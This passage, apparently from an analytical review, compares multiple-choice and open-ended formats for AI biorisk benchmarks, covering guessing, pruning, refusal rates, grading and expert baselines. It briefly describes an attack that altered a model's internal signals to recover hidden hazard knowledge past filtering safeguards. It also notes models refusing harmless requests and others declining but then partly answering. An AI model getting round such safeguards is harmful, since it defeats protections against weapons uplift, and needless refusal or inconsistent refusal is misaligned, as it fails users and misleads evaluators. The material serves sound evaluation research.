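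The objection is right about the word "shortcut", but it does less to weaken the case for open questions. A person asking a model for help doesn't supply options from which it could reconstruct anything. There is also some direct evidence that models rely on the options even when they have the question. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by working out their own answer. If that answer isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one. Without the options, they would have missed the mistake and passed it on to a user.

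### Pruning the guessable questions

A tester who worries about guessing can keep the options and prune the test instead, deleting the questions that models can answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues also did this. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly and called the remaining 868 "WMDP-Bio Robust". A program can still grade the answers by letter, and nobody has to write a rubric. The models they tested scored lower on the pruned set than on the full one.

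The published figures allow a check on how well the pruning worked. Llama 3.3 guessed 696 questions correctly before pruning. Removing the 405 pruned questions leaves 868, of which it guessed 291 correctly.

| Model | Options only, all 1,273 questions | Options only, remaining 868 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% | 26.8% |

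After filtering, two of the models score near chance and the third scores modestly above it. But their scores had to fall, because the filter removed exactly the questions these three had answered correctly. A different model might find cues that they missed.

Something similar happened with HellaSwag, the exam about everyday scenes. Another team had pruned it into a smaller set called GoldenSwag, and models that see only the options do worse on this set than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their guesser on the two sets, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag. The pruning had removed cues that models pick up without such training, but left many that a model can learn to use.

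Pruning can also delete sound questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, flagging a question only if models can answer it from the options *and* the question they infer differs from the real one. The tomato question might survive under that rule, whereas pruning would delete it if three models guessed calcium. O'Brien and colleagues didn't check what their models had inferred, so some of the 405 may have been fair tests of knowledge. Rewriting the options instead of deleting the question has its own risks. *BenchMarker* found that the distractors added in MMLU-Pro lowered scores, but that some were implausible and others were correct answers.

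Not everyone has adopted the pruned set. Meta's testers, in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, still gave results for all 1,273 biology questions.

Converting guessable questions to open-ended ones keeps many that pruning would discard. Without the options, test-takers can't pick the right answer just because it is the longest, so the question can stay in the exam. Even if all 197 questions that depend on their options were among the 405 guessable ones, 208 of the questions that pruning removes could still be asked openly, provided they pass the further checks that a single reference answer requires.

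The larger difference is that even perfect pruning would leave in place what advocates of open questions object to, which is success that depends on the list of options. If nobody could guess the answers to the remaining questions without reading the questions, a model that did read them could still rule out options it knows to be wrong, or recognise an answer it would never have produced. The person who vaguely remembers that calcium is involved would still get the mark.

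A model can recognise a correct answer without being able to recall it. Sondej and Yang tried several ways of making a model forget hazardous facts. One method, which directly trained the model to give the correct answer's words a lower score, was very effective at stopping it from recalling the answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Such a model would appear to have kept its knowledge on a pruned multiple-choice exam, but to have lost it when asked open-ended questions.

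Sondej and Yang regard recognising a harmful answer as much less harmful than recalling it, which supports testing with open questions. But they also took the model's remaining ability to recognise answers as a warning that this way of making it forget might fail in other respects, and they moved to methods that removed both recognition and recall. An open question would have shown what the model was likely to say at the time, but the multiple-choice options were needed to reveal that it still had some of the knowledge.

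## The case for keeping options or moving to practical tasks

Some people who doubt the value of converting the questions would keep the options, because a multiple-choice exam costs little to run and its marking leaves almost nothing to dispute. Others think that neither format shows whether a model would help anyone carry out a task, and would put the effort into practical tests instead.

### What the options are good for

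A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters and will give the same marks every time, but free answers need a judge. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection used both kinds of test on Beam, a model that anyone can download. For the multiple-choice tests in *Beam Model Technical Report*, a program checked each answer against the key. For the 96 open-ended questions of World Class Bio, three other language models voted on whether each answer was correct, and a separate judge looked for refusals. Reflection put the questions to each of 13 models three times, which comes to more than 11,000 individual votes. Any of those votes could be wrong, whereas comparing letters produces errors only when there is a formatting problem.

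Options also make it possible to test a base model, which is trained only to continue text, not to hold a conversation. Such a model may respond to an open question by writing another exam question instead of an answer. With options, a tester can still get a usable answer by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D, as in the usual WMDP method.

Epoch AI considers closed, automatically graded question sets the only biorisk tests that allow easy numerical comparison over time and between labs. But this advantage comes partly from the fixed procedure, not just from the answer options. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, uses the same scoring pipeline and settings for all of them, and includes practical computer tasks as well as exams. Results from an open-ended exam could be just as comparable if the tester kept the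 same grader throughout.

Multiple-choice exams can also change over time. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test had 322 questions in April 2026, when a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it. By July it had 279, and Reflection tested Beam on only the 107 without images. Beam also scored 52%, but the two models answered different sets of questions, so the matching scores don't show that they are equally good.

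### Does the score always err on the high side?

The main fault of options is that they may inflate scores, but the most interesting argument for keeping them is that a tester who relies on inflated scores errs on the side of caution. This argument builds on Li and colleagues' point, which Epoch AI shares, that a tester learns more from a low score than from a high one.

A model that could write the right answer unaided can also find it in a list of options and choose it, so it should never do worse with options than without. This reasoning rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail: that the model tries to answer, that the software records its choice properly, and that its own answer leads it to the right option.

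Refusals are the largest problem. In its April 2026 tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. On the questions they did answer, both outscored the pre-release GPT-5.5. Reflection's scoring rule for this test counts anything that doesn't match the key as wrong, including refusals, so a model that refuses 90% of the questions can't score above 10% and appears to know very little. Evaluators can address this by reporting refusals separately, or by counting them as correct, as OpenAI did on its know-how questions. Removing the answer options wouldn't solve the problem, because refusals lower scores on open-ended questions too.

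Recording errors are easier to catch, and both Meta and Reflection corrected for them.

The third assumption can fail because of a badly chosen distractor. Suppose the writer of the tomato question replaces "Frost damage to the flowers" with "Too much water". A gardener who would have blamed irregular watering, which a fair grader would accept, may now pick "Too much water" as the closest option and lose the mark. With the original four options, the same gardener would probably have settled on calcium. A multiple-choice score therefore usually, but not always, overestimates what a model could produce, and a tester should check for refusals and misleading options before treating a low score as reassuring.

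The argument also rarely applies now, because few models score low. Even Meta's Code World Model, a fairly small coding model, scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, 64.6% on chemistry and 63.6% on cybersecurity, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Meta released the model for anyone to download, and based its case on a comparison with three freely available models rather than on low scores. Those three scored between 83.2% and 86.4% on the biology questions. Based on a range of tests, including WMDP, Meta judged that its model added little to what people could already get.

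It is reasonable to use a multiple-choice exam this way, to compare the four models and no longer to clear them. If the options help all four about equally, the inflation cancels out. Balepur and Rudinger's finding that rankings barely change when guessing stops working gives some support for this. But the comparison can't show how dangerous any of the models is.

In Reflection's results, Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models and about twice the expert reference score of 31%. Reflection still rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited" after considering this test together with others, and noted that such exams don't measure laboratory work. That judgment may well be right. But an inflated score errs on the side of caution only if it makes somebody more cautious, and it offers no protection if developers respond to high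 scores by pointing to the limits of exams.

### Multiple-response items as a middle path

Some testers keep the options but make it much harder to work out the answer from them. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known test of weapons-relevant knowledge of this kind. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which describe a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and ask what matters for fixing it. The writers aimed to test practical knowledge that people can't simply look up, and they left out openly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

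The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test follows the same design. Its 100 questions cover laboratory work on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. A third test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, has 200 questions on ordinary laboratory methods.

All three tests use multiple-response items, with between four and ten statements each.

Adding "a fungicide will cure it" to the five statements used earlier gives a tomato item with six statements. A model can include or leave out each one, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections, or 63 if it has to choose at least one. A blind guess among those 63 succeeds about 1.6% of the time, compared with about 17% on a question with six options and a single right answer. The chance is 6.7% with four statements and about 0.1% with ten. Hints still help a guesser, since knowing that exactly two of the six statements are true would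 leave only 15 selections and raise the chance to 6.7%.

The same arithmetic affects how to read the scores. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets a six-statement item right with probability *p*⁶, which is 26% when *p* is 0.8 and 53% when *p* is 0.9. If every question had six statements, the experts' 22% on the virology test would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a model's 52% to about 90%. These figures are rough because the number of statements varies and mistakes tend to cluster in hard questions. Still, they show that a model scoring 52% knows more than half the subject, and that the scoring rule can turn a modest difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores.

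Meta's own biology test has 200 single-answer questions and 100 multiple-response ones. Code World Model scored 69.5% on the single-answer questions and 28.7% on the multiple-response ones. The two parts contain different questions, so the drop isn't purely an effect of format. All four models that Meta tested ranked in the same order on both parts, but the gap between the best and the worst was 7 points on the single-answer questions and 13.5 on the multiple-response ones. The harder format seems to separate models better, although with only 100 questions the margins of error are between 7 and 9 points either way, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

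SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (June 2026) nevertheless found that OpenAI's new model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

| Test | Format | Expert reference | Beam | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 22.1% | 52% (text-only questions) | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 33% | 48.5% | 56.2% | about 60% |
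| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple-response | 31% | 61% | 64.7% | – |
| World Class Bio | Open-ended | 14% | 37.9% | 53.2% | about 68% |

Experts often answered only the questions in their own field, so their scores aren't based on the same set of questions as the models' scores. On the virology questions that Beam took, experts scored 21.1%.

The last row counts against the expectation that open questions will bring models back below human level. Experts got their lowest score on World Class Bio, the open test, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made its largest gain over GPT-5.5 there. But World Class Bio also covers much rarer knowledge than the other tests, so the row doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

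The virology test is more useful for that question because its writers designed it to work in three formats: single-choice, multiple-response and open-ended with a rubric. Epoch AI notes that the multiple-response version was the hardest of the three for models. SecureBio recommends that version and used it to test the experts. Its difficulty is a strong point in its favour for testers who worry about inflated scores, and a program can still mark it.

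But the multiple-response format also removes the argument from caution. A model might explain blossom-end rot well to a gardener and then lose the mark by wrongly accepting the statement about aphids. If models score lower on multiple-response items than they do when answering in their own words, a low multiple-response score no longer sets a ceiling on what they could tell a user. It's hard to see how testers could have both the caution of single-choice questions and the difficulty of multiple-response ones.

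Giving credit for each statement separately would be more lenient. *The development of a Cannabis Knowledge Assessment Tool (CKAT)* describes a questionnaire for school pupils with 16 questions containing 64 statements, each of which the pupil marks true or false. Its developers preferred this format to ordinary multiple choice partly because it reveals incomplete understanding, whereas a single choice records only the pupil's preferred answer. However, a pupil who guesses gets half the statements right on average.

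The model reads the statements regardless of how a tester scores them, so it may correctly accept that uneven watering makes the rot more likely even if it would not have mentioned watering unprompted. Laurent and colleagues raised this objection to giving models a checklist, and it also applies to multiple-response items.

### Options built from real mistakes

Better wrong answers can also improve multiple-choice questions. The clearest evidence comes from physics teaching. In *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?*, Lin and Singh (2016) used two questions whose wrong answers came from research on the mistakes students make. In one university course, 185 students answered the questions with the options on their final exam, while 153 students in a similar course answered them without the options. The two groups had scored about equally on a standard physics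 test.

The first question concerned friction on an object resting on a slope. Of the students without options, 28% gave the right answer and 46% made the same mistake. Of those with options, 34% chose the right answer and 42% chose that mistake. On this question, the answers students chose closely matched the answers students wrote without options.

They did so less well on the second question, about the force on a roller-coaster cart at the top of a hump. 14% of students answered correctly without the options and 28% with them. Of the students who wrote their own answers, 9% said wrongly that the force equals the cart's weight, compared with 29% of those who saw that answer in the list. The options helped some students find the right answer and probably led others to a mistake they would not have made on their own.

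Lin and Singh emphasise the similarities. Between 84% and 88% of the free answers matched one of the listed options, and in both courses students who did better on the whole exam tended to do better on these questions. They also report correlations as high as 0.945 between multiple-choice marks and free-answer marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because no student took both versions. Lin and Singh sorted the free answers into the multiple-choice categories, gave each category a mark, and compared those marks with their rubric marks for the same answers. They had also chosen the partial marks for wrong options to match the rubric. When they gave credit only for the right option, the correlation on the roller-coaster question was 0.483.

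Assigning partial marks takes a lot of judgment. *Can Multiple-Choice Questions Simulate Free-Response Questions?* (2016), a shorter paper on the same experiment, gives one wrong answer to the friction question 0.2 of a mark, whereas the longer paper gives it 0.9. The correlation hardly changes, because only 3% of students gave that answer.

The study suggests that well-chosen options can preserve the ranking of students, and sometimes the distribution of their mistakes, but the share of right answers may still double. A hazard exam with a pass mark depends on that share. The evidence comes from only two questions and from people, who may respond to a list of options differently from language models. Lin and Singh recommend multiple choice for judging the average of a class and free response for following one student's reasoning. They don't propose replacing free-response exams.

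The method would still be worth borrowing. A tester could put the tomato question to many models without options, collect their wrong answers, and use the most common ones as distractors. "A fungus" would probably replace "frost". This should work better than having a model invent distractors, which is how many of those in MMLU-Pro were made. But newer models will make different mistakes, so testers would have to keep updating the distractors, and the exam would lose some of the comparability that made options attractive.

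### The case for practical tests

Those who favor practical tasks object that written questions, with or without answer options, test what someone knows, while the danger comes from what someone can get done. A person can know that tomatoes need steady watering, for example, and still let the soil dry out.

Lee and colleagues at RAND write that both multiple-choice and open-ended knowledge benchmarks "generally have low external validity to assessing risk". External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test. They think more practical questions would help, but they also want tests in which an AI agent, a model that can run software and work through a task in steps, does the work itself. They used both in their own report, asking models which programs suited particular functions and having agents operate two such programs. All seven models could identify suitable programs,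 but most couldn't operate the two with complete consistency. Many of the failures came from mishandled data or trouble working unsupervised. Questions about the programs would not have revealed these weaknesses in either format.

Beam's results are further evidence that exam scores can poorly predict performance on practical tasks. Beam came first of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but eleventh on each of two computer-based design tasks. The exact ranks are not very reliable, because each task used only ten targets and Beam did better when Reflection counted the best of its three attempts.

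Epoch AI examined all the tests that labs were using in 2025, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs to develop a biological weapon, but that nobody could rule this out, so Anthropic's precaution was reasonable. Sceptics point to manual skill, which people acquire by doing, and to the need for a well-equipped laboratory, neither of which a written exam measures. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overrate the importance of manual skill, but accepts that only physical trials could settle the matter.

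It did, however, rate the virology test as far more informative than WMDP, many of whose questions it compared to a science quiz. On that view, replacing quiz questions with practical ones might improve a hazard exam more than removing the options from its existing questions.

Even people who build these exams acknowledge their limits. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes SecureBio's own virology test as "pretty limited" because it covers only a single question and reply. A real user would come back if the advice didn't work.

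Pencharz and colleagues designed the AI Security Institute's long-form tasks to address weaknesses they see in short questions. They argue that short questions don't require a model to plan, and that because experts invent these questions instead of taking them from real conversations, they may not test the knowledge a user lacks. Averaging scores over a whole science can also hide that a model is very strong in one narrow area. In a long-form task, the model must write complete instructions. The published example is harmless: the model must explain how to engineer a petunia that resists a weedkiller without passing the trait to other plants.

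A grading model scores each plan from 0 to 10, and a plan that scores 5 or more counts as feasible. To reach any level, a plan must meet all the requirements of the levels below it. One early omission can therefore keep a good plan at 2, so the grader also awards points for each useful element. In some runs, the model that wrote the plan can revise it after follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of itself.

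A long-form task is closer to real help than any exam question, but it is still a written test. Nobody carries out the plan, and Pencharz and colleagues say it is unclear whether good plans correlate with useful help in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why something failed. Long answers are also harder to mark. When human experts checked a sample of plans that the grading model had called feasible, they lowered the marks of more than 70%, often because a plan hadn't named a component that the rubric required. Those plans came from 2024 models, so they show little about current abilities, but long answers are still difficult to mark.

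Human uplift studies avoid some of these problems by measuring what people achieve. Defenders of exams reply that such studies are too slow and expensive to run for every model, since developers release new models every few months and may give outside testers only days with them. SecureBio, for example, had access to the pre-release GPT-5.5 for about a week. Epoch AI suggests running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of at each release.

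Physical trials can also mislead. A trial may exaggerate the danger if the organisers choose too simple a task or provide a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It may understate the danger if participants have only a few weeks and no strong motive, since a real attacker might persist for years.

The cost argument is a convincing reason to keep some kind of exam, since most models would otherwise go untested. It doesn't favour multiple choice over open questions, because graders can also mark short free answers within days. A better way to choose between the formats would be to check both against the occasional trials. Testers could give several models the same exam in both formats, measure how much each model helped people with a harmless laboratory task, and see which scores better predicted that help.

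## Why scores fall, and how much of the fall is real

Models usually score lower when testers take the options away. In published comparisons, the drop ranges from barely visible to more than 20%. Some of this variation comes from the models and the subject, but a good deal comes from how researchers set up the comparison, because several of the best-known figures come from comparisons where the questions differed as well as the format.

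A clean comparison requires testing the same model on the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, then checking why the scores differ. Hardly anyone has done this with questions about hazardous knowledge, so most of the evidence comes from exams on harmless subjects or from methods that only partly resemble open-ended answering.

### Options, fewer options to guess from, and cloze scoring

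The most detailed figures for hazard items come from O'Brien and colleagues, who scored seven small models on WMDP's biology questions. They trained one of the models themselves on unfiltered text, and the other six are freely available.

| Model | All 1,273 questions, options shown | 868 harder-to-guess questions, options shown | 1,076 questions, cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
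| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| The researchers' own model | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |

The first fall in each row comes from removing questions, not from changing their format. The researchers' own model scored 52.79% on all 1,273 questions, with 73.33% on the 405 that pruning removes and 43.20% on the 868 that remain. Its answers stayed the same, but its score fell because pruning removed the questions it did best on.

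The fall from multiple-choice to cloze scoring does involve the format, but here too the questions differ, because O'Brien and colleagues first left out 197 that don't work without options. They don't give multiple-choice scores for the other 1,076, but we can calculate the minimum effect of cloze scoring. Their own model got 672 of the 1,273 questions right with options. Even if those 672 included all 197 omitted questions, it would have got 475 of the remaining 1,076 right, or 44.1%, compared with 36.34% by cloze scoring. So at least 8 of the 16 points it lost must come from the change of method. By the same calculation, the change accounts for at least 18 of the 24 points OLMo-2 7B lost.

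The model probably loses those points because it can no longer compare the options and depends more on their exact wording. Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the loss, since a model that knows nothing scores about 25% in either format.

The cloze scores in the last column of the table are weak evidence of what these models could have written. Chandak and colleagues tested cloze scoring on hard competition mathematics, where a program can verify free answers and a multiple-choice version of the questions exists. They scored one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by several methods and measured how well each agreed, question by question, with the correctness of the model's free answers. Their measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Multiple choice reached 0.26 and cloze scoring 0.07. Mathematics is probably an especially bad case, since cloze scoring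 gives a model no room to work anything out, and factual biology may suit it better.

The mathematics results also show that two formats can produce nearly the same average score while giving the model credit for different questions. In another method, the model judged each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, but agreement on individual questions was only 0.43.

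### The same questions asked both ways

Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models with and without answer options on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science exam. They used the 126 questions that had passed their manual check. Scores dropped by more than 20% across models when the options were removed, and the best model reached 60% without them. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop across so many models, because a score on 126 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Unclear questions are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had already removed them.

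These models are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in November 2023 and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Today's models would surely score much higher than 60% when answering in their own words, but we don't know how far they would still fall below their scores with options.

Lee and colleagues at RAND found almost no gap between the two formats. They put each of their 61 questions about biological software to seven models from early 2026, three times in each format. On the 32 questions that asked which program performs a certain function, six of the seven models scored above 80% when given the list of 53 programs, and all seven scored slightly lower without it. Scores on the other 29 questions, which described a design task, were lower in both formats and again generally a little higher with the list. With so few questions, a small gap for any one model could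 be chance. The fact that all seven models scored lower without the list on the first set is better evidence that it helped.

Several features of this test would keep the gap small. A blind guess among 53 programs succeeds about 2% of the time, so a model that knows 80% of the answers gains less than half a percentage point by guessing the rest. The list gave only names, with no descriptions to help a model rule programs out. The models could also search the web, so they didn't need the tester to supply a list of candidates. The open-ended marking accepted suitable programs that weren't on the list, which can only have raised the open scores. A typical hazard exam has none of these features. It has four options, no web access and one reference answer, so the RAND result is a poor guide to what would happen if testers converted WMDP.

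### From 81% to 43.5% on laboratory troubleshooting

ProtocolQA, the set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures, shows a much bigger change, though the comparison is looser. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it reported that the model scored 81% on the multiple-choice version. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%. OpenAI used the test, among others, to support its view that the model couldn't give a novice meaningful help with laboratory work. Critics objected that a test can support this conclusion only if it is easier than helping a novice and the model still fails it, whereas o1-preview had done about as well as the experts.

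On the short-answer version that OpenAI now uses, the best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5%, below the strong expert's 54%. So a much newer model scored much lower, and OpenAI's models went from matching the experts to scoring below them.

The experts' score also fell by 25 points, so the open questions must be harder for everyone or the marking stricter. Only part of the fall can be due to special help that models get from answer options. The two expert scores aren't strictly comparable, because 79% is the score for a group of experts and 54% is the score for a strong individual expert. A typical expert would presumably score below 54% on the open version, which would put the best model closer to human level than it first appears.

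### What guessing and elimination are worth

Rearranging the guessing formula, score = k + (1 − k) × g, gives *k*, the share of questions whose answers the model could produce, from its score and *g*, its success rate on the rest:

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

Blind guessing among four options gives *g* = 0.25, so a score of 70% means that the model could have produced 60% of the answers. If the model can always rule out two wrong options, *g* is 0.5, and the same score means that it could have produced only 40% of them. On the tomato question, *g* is also 0.5 for a gardener who can rule out only the virus and the frost.

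| Score with options | Answers it could produce if g = 0.25 | Answers it could produce if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 87% | 80% |

The correction for guessing shrinks as scores rise, because the model has fewer questions left to guess. GPT-5.2 scores 92% on GPQA. Blind guessing would account for about 3 of those points, or 8 if the model could always rule out two options first. If a model with that score dropped by 20 points without the options, it would have to be recognising most of the answers it couldn't produce.

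The formula can also estimate *g* when both scores are available. A model that scores 80% with options and 60% without them must have picked correctly on half of the questions it couldn't answer freely. The best models in Chandak and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond comparison had roughly these scores, if their 20% drop is in percentage points. Half is twice the rate of blind guessing, so most of those models' gain from seeing the options came from something better than luck, such as elimination or recognition.

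Good distractors can push *g* below 0.25, and the standard correction for guessing can then badly understate what people know. In Lin and Singh's physics experiment, 28% of students answered the friction question correctly without options, and 34% of a similar group did so with them. That makes *g* about 0.08, worse than picking at random, because one of the wrong options matched a mistake that many students already believed. The standard correction assumes blind guessing, so applying it to the 34% would give an estimate that only 12% of the students knew the answer.

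O'Brien and colleagues trained another version of their model on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Accuracy fell from 73.33% to 49.14% on WMDP's 405 easily guessed questions, and from 43.20% to 34.68% on the other 868. On both sets, the model lost about half of its lead over the 25% expected from blind guessing. If the original model had answered the guessable questions using only surface features, such as the length of the options, removing this material should have made little difference to its score on them. This doesn't prove that the original model knew the answers, because a model may need some biology to notice which option looks odd. But a tester who treats every correct answer on the 405 questions as a lucky guess is probably correcting too much.

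### Marks lost for other reasons

A model that answers "irregular watering" to the original tomato stem loses a mark because of the answer key. Such losses can be large. Of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions that Chandak and colleagues checked by hand, 307 were too vague or had more than one right answer, even though a model had already screened them. Suppose a model could give good answers to 70% of such an exam, but none of its good answers to the faulty questions matched the reference answers. Its score would drop by 27 points for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In practice the loss would be smaller, since many good answers would match, but a careless conversion could plausibly produce a drop as large as the one on GPQA-Diamond.

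Unfamiliarity with a format can also lower scores, in multiple choice as well as in open questions. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filtered models scored low because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. They gave the original model and a filtered one extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exam documents, none of them related to biological threats. On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, the original model improved from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice wasn't the cause. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent check for open questions, where a model trained mostly on exams might be at a disadvantage.

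Grading errors can raise or lower scores. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, a grader that fails 5% of the correct answers lowers its score by 3 points, and one that passes 5% of the incorrect answers raises it by 2. Errors at that rate can't explain a 20-point drop, but they could hide a gap as small as RAND's or create a false one.

### Refusals

SecureBio found in April 2026 that the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on the open-ended World Class Bio and refused 4.9% of the questions. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% and scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, or about 48% if its refusals count as wrong. GPT-5.5 therefore scores higher than GPT-5.4 only if refusals count as wrong rather than being excluded.

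SecureBio calls the second kind of score refusal-corrected. The correction assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the rest, and there is no particular reason to expect that. GPT-5.4's true score could be anywhere from 48%, if it would have answered every refused question wrong, to 64%, if it would have answered them all correctly. The correction is almost useless when a model refuses most of the questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its corrected score is based on fewer than ten questions.

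Removing the options probably makes models refuse more often, since writing out a sensitive answer is a bigger step than picking letters. GPT-5.5's results fit this idea. It refused no questions on two of SecureBio's three multiple-response tests, 0.1% on the third, and 4.9% on the open-ended test, World Class Bio. But GPT-5.4 did the reverse, refusing 35% of the multiple-response pathogen test and only about 16% of World Class Bio. The subject of the questions evidently matters at least as much as their format. Safeguards outside the model further complicate the comparison, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with one of them, a filter for biological content, switched off.

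Lee and colleagues had a useful way to separate the effect of refusals from a lack of knowledge. Several of their models refused many of the design-task questions, which would have lowered their scores even if they could have answered correctly. But scores also fell for the freely downloadable models, which rarely refused, and for the other models on the questions they did answer. So the design questions were harder for the models, or at least different enough to cause mistakes, and refusals lowered some models' scores further.

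A refusal also doesn't reliably show that the user would get no help. One model in the RAND tests declined a question and then offered to help if the user described a harmless purpose. On SecureBio's computer-based tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined but then supplied part or all of the answer. Models can also refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test for this, with questions such as how to kill a Python process, which is a routine computing task. Testers therefore need to publish the number of refusals beside the score, and preferably read some of them.

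### Working through a drop

An invented example shows how a tester might separate these causes. A model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. When the tester removes the options, the model gets 45 right, an apparent drop of 25 points.

Fifteen of the stems are unclear without their options. The model got 12 of those right with options and 3 without. Excluding them from both scores leaves 58 out of 85 with options (68%) and 42 out of 85 without (49%), a drop of 19 points. The model also refused 5 of the remaining open questions, 4 of which it had answered correctly with options. Excluding these 5 as well leaves 54 out of 80 (67.5%) and 42 out of 80 (52.5%), a drop of 15 points. An expert then rereads the free answers and finds two that the grader wrongly failed, which raises the open score to 44 out of 80 (55%).

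These corrections remove half of the original 25-point drop. For the remaining 12.5 points, the formula gives *g* = 0.28, so this model did little better than blind guessing on the questions it couldn't answer in open-ended form. A tester who published the raw drop would have reported twice the real overstatement, which was modest. With other numbers, most of the drop could remain after the same steps, as on GPQA-Diamond.

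Apart from the expert's time, this takes little work. The tester mainly has to keep each question's score in both formats, but published reports often give only the totals.

### Whether the format would change a decision

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options changes how models rank, because some lose more than others. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell well down the ranking on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Several smaller commercial models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to rise. The researchers think this is because companies tune such models for conversation, where the models have to answer in their own words.

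This result can be reconciled with Balepur and Rudinger's if models differ little in how much they gain from surface cues and more in how much they gain from seeing the right answer. Balepur and Rudinger's rankings barely changed when they made it useless to guess from the options alone. But the models could still see the options next to the question, so they could rule some out or recognise an answer they wouldn't have thought of.

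The WMDP figures support the same conclusion. Removing the guessable questions did not change the order of the seven models. With cloze scoring, three pairs of neighbours changed places, and Tulu-3 overtook Llama 3.1 for first. Each cloze score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so some of these swaps may be chance. The change at the bottom of the table is less likely to be chance, because Gemma-3 4B beat the researchers' own model by 8 points with answer options and was level with it without them.

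The choice between safeguards can also depend on the question format. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering a model's training text with *circuit breaking*, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous material disrupts its internal processing. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice hazard questions, but filtering gave slightly lower scores under cloze scoring, bringing the model down to about chance. A developer with time for only one safeguard might choose differently depending on which test it ran, although the differences were small and the researchers found that the two worked best together.

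The two formats disagreed more sharply when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the safeguards. In one attack, they searched for changes to the model's internal signals that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied those changes while it answered new ones. Against the filtered models, this worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not with cloze scoring. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams. If so, a tester who used only multiple choice would have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was still there and that filtering had failed, when the model had only become better at taking tests. This is a strong reason to run a second format before giving up on a safeguard, but a weaker reason to trust the second format alone, given how poorly cloze scoring did in mathematics.

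### Models against experts on open questions

Models can still outscore human experts when the options are removed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private exams, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts later that year. By the end of 2025 they exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60% in relative terms, which in biology means a score of about 61%.

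The questions had no answer options, so none of that lead comes from elimination or lucky guesses. The experts answered the same open-ended questions, which removes the main weakness of the ProtocolQA comparison. The experts' level of skill is less certain, because the institute also accepted people with equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, and a policy specialist may not be the best baseline for laboratory technique.

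SecureBio's more recent results are consistent with this. In April 2026, the pre-release GPT-5.5 beat every expert on World Class Bio except one, who had answered only two questions. The converted ProtocolQA questions remain the exception.

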